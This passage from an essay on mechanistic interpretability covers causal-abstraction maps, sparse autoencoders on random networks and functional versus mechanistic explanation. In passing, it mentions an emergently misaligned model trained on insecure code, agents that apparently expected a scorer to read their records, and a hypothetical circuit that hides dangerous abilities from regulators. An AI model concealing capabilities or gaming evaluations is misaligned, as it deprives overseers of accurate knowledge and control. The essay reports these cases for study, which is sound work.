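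XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are only sixteen pairs of base and source on which a wrong algorithm could fail. A larger task has more pairs, but also more algorithms that could fit. The problem also occurs in larger cases. The first example in *Evaluating Explanations* is the two conflicting accounts of networks that combine permutations.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

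Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search isn't limited to straight directions, a limit that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. They allowed any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of numbers. As before, the researcher replaces some of these numbers with the source's, then converts the result back into activations.

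Sutter and colleagues proved that under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must do the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models but acknowledge that some can fail. For example, they show that newly initialised transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, but only if the numbers are exact, and real chips round them.

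The adder shows roughly why this works. Suppose a network adds all three numbers at once and never computes a + b. Because its activations differ for every input, a complicated enough map can identify the base as (1, 2, 3) and the source as (4, 5, 6), calculate 9 + 3, and produce activations that make the network output 12. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition. Chalmers's machine with a complete record of its inputs had the same weakness, and the activations serve as that record here.

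A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. Their first task is to decide, given four short lists of numbers, whether lists 1 and 2 are equal if and only if lists 3 and 4 are. A small network had learned this almost perfectly. How well the algorithm that checks both equalities matched each layer depended on the maps allowed. With only linear maps, it matched the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network checks the equalities. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map gave a match of over 80% even for a network with random weights.

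Sutter and colleagues' other task was to complete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but the non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% on it before and throughout training.

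The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, so it doesn't cover these last results, which suggest that the problem is even wider than the proof shows. But the maps could not match one algorithm, which copies the first of the four lists and calculates the answer from the copy. It scored around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. If so, the claim that a map can match any algorithm holds in principle, but whether a particular map succeeds depends on how much computation it can do.

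### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, although they don't start from a proposed algorithm. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature from example texts that activated it. To score a description, the researchers marked some tokens in new examples and asked the model whether these were the ones that activated the feature.

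In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores still depended on the input. They fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random starting vector. A random network passes on much of the structure of its input. If a word is rare, for example, the activations it produces are rare too. An autoencoder can find those activations and a language model can describe them, and the description may well be accurate even though the network hasn't learned anything.

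The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in small models. Features in later layers of trained models also tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while most features in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The problem therefore lies mainly in the average scores, where a feature for one word counts as much as a feature for an abstract idea.

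*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used a different baseline, an autoencoder made of random directions, and found that these directions had no interpretable effect on the output, even in late layers. Intervening on features can therefore expose some that describing their activity cannot.

### What it costs to rule matches out

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can turn and select directions but can't do much calculation of their own. In Sutter and colleagues' largest Pythia model, the linear score behaved as a useful test should, rising roughly in step with the model's ability and coming close to 100% only at the end of training. But researchers then have to assume in advance how networks store information, which is one of the things they want to find out. If a network stores a value in a non-linear way, the test won't detect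 it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, where it scored low. A map that had found the network's own record of word order should have worked for any names, so this map had probably memorised facts about particular ones. The test is easy to run, and failing it is convincing evidence against a map, but researchers have to decide which inputs count as different. The maps for the four-list task did work on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have exposed them. A finite set of tests also cannot guarantee a match on the remaining inputs.

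Researchers could also prefer the shortest explanation, if they count the length of the map as well as the algorithm. This rules out Putnam's mapping, which needs a new entry for every minute and is as long as the record it describes. A map that recognises each input separately does little better. But *Evaluating Explanations* lists three measures of simplicity, which can rank the same explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information out of activations also argued about how complex a classifier may be, and Sutter and colleagues say they never settled it. Preferring short explanations can also lead researchers to a false one. If a language model adds numbers with thousands of narrow rules, they would wrongly choose a simple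 algorithm that is shorter and fits nearly as well.

Comparing a trained network with a random one requires no theory of simplicity. If a method scores 100% on both, the score is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. But researchers have to repeat every experiment on the random network, and the result depends on how its weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the initial weights did. The comparison also can't distinguish between two algorithms that fit the trained network but not the random one.

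The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation might only need to predict what a network will do, or help people to change it. Someone who wants to steer an XOR network has little reason to care which of two algorithms it uses if both predict the effect of every change she might make. But two explanations that make the same predictions for all the old experiments can make different predictions for a new one, and a safety claim usually concerns untested situations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject this option and argue that every network has one ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations. The XOR results don't refute them, because there may be a single correct explanation that the current tests can't pick out.

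### Rules for getting from results to mechanisms

None of these remedies is enough alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes a procedure for combining different kinds of evidence. The procedure starts from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. In causal abstraction, the map is therefore part of the evidence, so a score means little without a description of the map used to obtain it.

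Researchers should then treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. They should check whether the network uses the information they found there, and work out what the unit does with it. An intervention may not be enough, as the transistor lesions showed. The paper gives the example of zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change had also disrupted other circuits. Language models can also compensate for damage. When researchers remove an attention head, later components sometimes take over part of its work.

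The next step is to find out how the parts depend on each other, which often requires intervening on more than one at a time. When a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show related activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover. This suggested that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A similar experiment on the adder would copy in the activations for S from a run on (4, 5, 6) and those for c from a run on (7, 8, 9) at the same time. If the two sets of activations hold the values the algorithm assigns to them, and nothing else affects the answer, the network should output 18 whatever its base input is.

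Finally, researchers should look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and use it to reconsider their unit of analysis. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders can produce different features that span much the same directions, so the set of directions may be a better unit than any one feature.

These principles don't limit how complex a map may be, so they don't by themselves prevent the matches that Sutter and colleagues found. They do suggest further tests, such as training the XOR network many times from different random weights to see which of the two algorithms keeps matching under the same simple map. An algorithm that matches only one of the networks may match it by chance. But separately trained networks can also learn different methods, according to the original account of the clock and the pizza, so an algorithm that fails to match the others could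 still be right for the one it matches.

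## Whether functional explanations need mechanisms

If several algorithms fit a network equally well, researchers may know what the network does long before they can establish how it does it. Some philosophers would say that an account of what it does is an unfinished explanation, while others think it can be a complete one. They developed these positions for psychology and neuroscience, and AI researchers have since had a similar argument about where the study of a network should begin.

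### Functional analysis as an unfinished mechanism

On the traditional view, psychologists explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, as Cummins described, and can leave the study of the brain to neuroscientists. The philosopher Barberis separates two theses in this view: Distinctness, that functional and mechanistic explanations are different kinds of explanation, and Autonomy, that each is independent of the other. Autonomy implies Distinctness, so a successful argument against Distinctness also refutes Autonomy.

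Piccinini and the philosopher Carl Craver made such an argument in 2011. In a blog post about it, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations". Suppose someone explains how a cash register does sums by saying that it adds the units, carries, and then adds the tens. On this view, that is a mechanistic explanation that leaves out the wheels. It isn't a separate kind of explanation, because describing the wheels would complete it without replacing any of it.

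Rumana (2025) reconstructs the argument for requiring mechanisms in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*: no activity can occur without an object that performs it, so describing only the activities omits part of what the behaviour depends on. Critics accept that activities need objects but deny that explaining an activity therefore requires describing the object.

Craver had also worried that if the steps in an analysis don't have to correspond to real parts, it would show only how a system might produce its behaviour. The decimal and binary accounts of a cash register predict the same sums, and someone who isn't allowed to look at the parts seems to have no way to choose between them.

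### Explanations that leave out the parts

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that a guess about how a system works becomes an established account as evidence accumulates, and that this evidence need not come from the system's parts. For example, a psychologist who breaks down a child's ability to do division into copying numbers, multiplying and adding can test the child on each skill separately.

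Rumana takes a better example from Shapiro's *Mechanism or Bust?* (2017), an experiment from the 1960s. Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. If people check the list one number at a time and stop at a match, a list of six takes 3.5 checks on average when the number is there and six when it isn't, so "yes" answers should be faster. Sternberg found that they took as long as "no" answers, and concluded that people check the whole list even after finding a match. He learned something about the procedure without examining a brain. The equal times don't fully settle the question, though, because comparing the test number with the whole list at once would also produce them.

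Weiskopf makes the more ambitious claim that some good models contain components that match no part of the brain. In a model of object recognition by Hummel and Biederman, cells that represent features of the same object fire at the same time, and special links between them carry the timing signal at infinite speed. Hummel and Biederman knew that no such links exist. But distant brain regions do synchronise, and the links let the model include this fact without explaining it. The model matches people's performance in several ways. For example, it recognises mirror images almost as well as the originals and does worse when an image is rotated.

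One objection is that this is an immature mechanistic model, and that later research will replace the links with something real. Weiskopf accepts that this may happen to some models but sees no guarantee that it will happen to all. The links still limit what the model can explain. It can explain why rotated images are harder, but it would wrongly predict the effects of an injury that slows the signals between brain regions.

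The disagreement is partly about what counts as a part. Weiskopf means distinct and fairly localised things, such as an ion channel. Interpretability researchers already treat a direction spread over thousands of neurons as a part, and by their standard some of Weiskopf's functional models would count as mechanistic. Using the word this broadly leaves Piccinini and Craver with a weaker claim, because if any causal organisation is a mechanism, a defender of functional explanation would find little in their thesis to deny.

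### One function, many mechanisms

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the classic argument for autonomy in 1974. Different mechanisms can perform the same function, so a generalisation about the function may have no counterpart at the level of the parts. For example, every machine that adds correctly gives the same total whatever order the goods are entered in, whether it uses steel wheels, brass wheels or silicon. Someone who studied only the wheels would miss how general this is. In a later chapter, *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf distinguishes two claims that the argument might support: that psychologists may use categories that correspond to nothing in neuroscience, and that their models can be adequate explanations on their own.

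Rumana reports that Jaegwon Kim replied with the example of jade. Two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade because they share properties such as toughness and a green colour. But what a geologist learns from samples of jadeite may not hold for nephrite, because the two have different causal powers. Kim concluded that a function with several mechanisms doesn't support reliable generalisations either.

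The algorithms for modular addition suggest that Fodor and Kim are each right about some generalisations. Intact networks give the same answers whether they add by the clock method or the pizza method. If a researcher reduces both to a single circle, the pizza network fails on particular pairs of numbers and the clock network doesn't. Generalisations that cover both networks are therefore reliable only while both are working normally.

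### Where the two sides part

Piccinini and Craver want an explanation to include everything a behaviour depends on. Weiskopf thinks a model explains a system's behaviour if the evidence supports it, it describes the system's organisation accurately, and we can use it to answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. The model doesn't have to let anyone control the system. For example, physicists can explain why a disc of gas around a black hole behaves like a viscous fluid, although they can't manipulate it.

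Rumana shows that these standards suit different questions. Suppose someone asks why Sternberg's participants took equally long to answer "yes" and "no", rather than longer to answer "no". It is enough to say that they always checked the whole list, and details about their neurons would add nothing. If someone instead asks for everything that made a difference to one person's response on one occasion, the answer has to include the structures in that person's brain. Rumana concludes that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for narrow questions like the first, and for general explanations of a type of behaviour, but is plausible for the full explanation of a single event.

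For such events, Rumana thinks the remaining disagreement is about what tasks are. In Sternberg's experiment, pulling one lever was the right response because of his instructions and the numbers on the list. If this correctness doesn't depend on what happens inside the participant, then an explanation of how people get the answer right refers to something outside the mechanism. But if a task is only what a mechanism does, or what it evolved to do, functional analysis refers to nothing beyond the mechanism. Rumana favours the view that tasks are independent of mechanisms, but argues only for what follows if they are.

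Arithmetic in language models gives the independent view some support. When researchers reversed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, it answered 98, which was wrong because of the rules of addition. No one could discover the error by tracing features alone, since the altered network computed 98 by the same kind of steps that usually give 95. This shows that a mechanism isn't the whole explanation of an error, but not that researchers can do without one.

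### Building up from the parts of a network

The AI research programme closest to Piccinini and Craver's starts with the parts. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) reports that Chris Olah has compared a network's weights to "a binary computer program". A programmer who has only the binary can try to recover the procedure it encodes, and Olah and colleagues set out to do the same for networks.

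Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe their best-known case, a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. For each neuron, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, and they sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors. Filters for simple edges and stripes fed detectors for rough lines, which fed detectors for lines and early curves, which fed the detectors for full curves.

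A neuron that seems to detect curves might respond only to a few familiar curved objects. The researchers therefore tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of them also set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed procedure, and this network responded very similarly to the same images. This is strong evidence, because the description was complete enough to build from. However, the circuit contains about 50,000 weights, and curve detection is an early step in recognition. The case shows that a mechanism can be recovered from a trained network, but not that anyone could do this for a whole language model.

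### Starting from the behaviour of the whole

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott think that trying to explain AI systems through their mechanisms is probably hopeless. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Large networks are complex systems too, with a huge number of weak connections. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce them to a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

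They also argue from the field's record. One group spent months finding the parts of DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla that performed one task, but those parts explained the model's performance less well when the question's format changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. According to AI Frontiers' edition of the essay, researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

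Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They don't think safety requires a mechanistic understanding, because developers can set safety objectives and adjust a model's representations directly until the model meets those objectives.

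Kästner and Crook reply to the argument from size that nobody has to examine every weight, because the same pattern often recurs many times in a network and an abstract description may be enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), rejects the charge that mechanistic work is reductionist. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms without treating the smallest as the most real. By this standard, representation engineering is itself partly mechanistic, since it identifies something inside the network and intervenes on it.

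The argument about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty simplifies a network far more than a circuit does, and can leave out at least as many exceptions. The argument from the record is stronger. Several of the failures occurred when researchers applied a method that had worked on one set of inputs to a different set, so even a detailed account of parts may not hold outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it.

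### Practical use and propositional attitudes

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers judge methods by how useful they are on concrete problems. This standard favours neither direction of work. The comparison on harmful requests would count against sparse autoencoders, no matter how interpretable their features looked. The standard's weakness is that a method can succeed on a test problem for reasons nobody understands, and then researchers can't predict when it will stop working.

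Chalmers proposed in 2025 to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that a house is on fire or intending to set it on fire. Philosophers distinguish the proposition from a system's attitude to it, because believing something is very different from intending to bring it about. According to Williams and colleagues, Chalmers points out that talk of "features" also hides what kind of content a network represents. A feature might stand for a thing or a property, such as fire, or for a fact, such as that the house is on fire. Researchers don't yet know whether or how networks build representations of facts out of representations of things.

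People described the Hugging Face agents as having beliefs and aims. The agents seemed to believe, for example, that a scorer would read their records. Dennett would accept this description if it predicted their behaviour well. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a network need more than successful predictions. Some trained classifiers to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and took the result to be the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such classifiers often failed on new kinds of statement, and objected that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then collected new data and altered the activations to see whether the model's outputs changed. Explaining behaviour by beliefs therefore still raises questions about mechanism, though researchers could answer them without tracing a complete circuit.

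### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Williams and colleagues, like Kästner and Crook, think researchers should study mechanism and behaviour together. A search for a mechanism begins with a behaviour to explain, and studying that behaviour carefully can rule out candidate mechanisms before anyone examines the network's internals. Sternberg used response times to do this for memory. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for similarly informative patterns in the behaviour of AI models, especially in unusual cases and in how performance breaks down.

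Williams and colleagues give introspection as one example. Early studies measured only whether models described themselves accurately, but a model could do this by using general knowledge about systems like itself. After the philosopher Robert Long pointed this out, researchers tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. This test measures only behaviour, but its result bears on whether the model has access to its own internal states. In later experiments, researchers also intervened on models by injecting concepts. A 2026 study found that models can notice an injection without identifying what was injected, and Williams and colleagues treat this finding as a further result of the same exchange.

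Williams and colleagues also deny that a network has one true set of parts. A sparse autoencoder may represent something as one feature or split it into several, depending on the settings researchers choose. They suggest that both divisions may be useful for different purposes, though many researchers regard the variation as a defect of the method. Their view conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has one ideal explanation. It also means that researchers must specify an explanation's purpose before asking whether a functional explanation is enough.

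### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

A functional explanation is usually the easiest way to predict what a system will do with new inputs of a familiar kind. Someone who knows that a program translates can predict its answer to a word she has never tried. McCoy and colleagues also predicted failures this way, using GPT-4's training task to work out which texts it would decode badly.

Kästner and Crook's main example in support of mechanisms is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. A method that highlights the important part of the image would have pointed to the label but not explained why it affected the classification. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing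 and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

The training task also offers a hint, since the text that accompanies a picture often repeats words visible in it. But that task is consistent with many weaknesses, and researchers found which one CLIP had by examining its neurons. Researchers need a mechanism to predict a system's behaviour when new conditions could make it do its job differently or stop doing it. They also have to check the mechanism under varied conditions, or their explanation may fail as the Chinchilla one did.

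### Repairing a fault

To identify a fault, an engineer has to know what the system is supposed to do, that is, its function. To repair the fault, she needs a cause she can change, and Williams and colleagues see helping people make such changes as a main virtue of mechanistic explanation. The relevant mechanism may lie outside the network's features. When Claude's software dropped the most probable token, a perfect account of how Claude chooses words would only have helped Anthropic's engineers rule out the weights as the cause, and they had to know about number formats and an approximate ranking operation to fix the problem.

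Some repairs don't require knowing the cause of the problem. OpenAI's researchers almost eliminated misaligned answers in a model trained on insecure code by training it briefly on correct health advice, and they could have done so without knowing about the toxic persona feature. Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach is well suited to such repairs. But a repair may work for an irrelevant reason. For example, the quick recovery that Rao and colleagues first saw depended largely on the length of the good answers. An engineer who doesn't know the cause can't check whether it has gone, and so has to keep testing the behaviour.

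### Grounds for trust

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model to an oracle when nobody knows how the model works. If an oracle gives no reasons, people can believe it only on outside evidence, such as its past accuracy. Such evidence is often enough. A good record in similar conditions justifies relying on a translation program to read menus, even if the user knows nothing about its layers.

People affected by a decision may need a different kind of explanation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions assessments where the law requires decisions to be explainable. A rejected applicant mostly wants to know what the decision depended on and what would have changed it. Comparing outcomes for slightly different inputs can often show this, while a list of circuits would be of little use to her.

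A past record is much weaker evidence about untested conditions, and developers can't test a powerful system in every situation it may encounter. Kästner and Crook cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for its AI Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk system should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of it. They argue that this requires knowing how the system works, and that the public often trusts a technology because people believe some expert knows how it works.

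The expert's knowledge doesn't have to be complete. Thompson and Layzell had good reason to think their evolved circuit would not drift into another mode, although they never found out how it measured time. A partial account of the mechanism can justify trust if it covers the failure that people fear. But it justifies only as much trust as the evidence for it supports, and the same test results may fit several mechanisms.

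Knowing how a mechanism works also doesn't settle whether people should want it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information a model has. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third directs a user who describes sharp chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector for concealment might flag all three. Developers should remove the first and probably keep the other two, but to tell them apart they need to know what each circuit is for and whose interests it serves.
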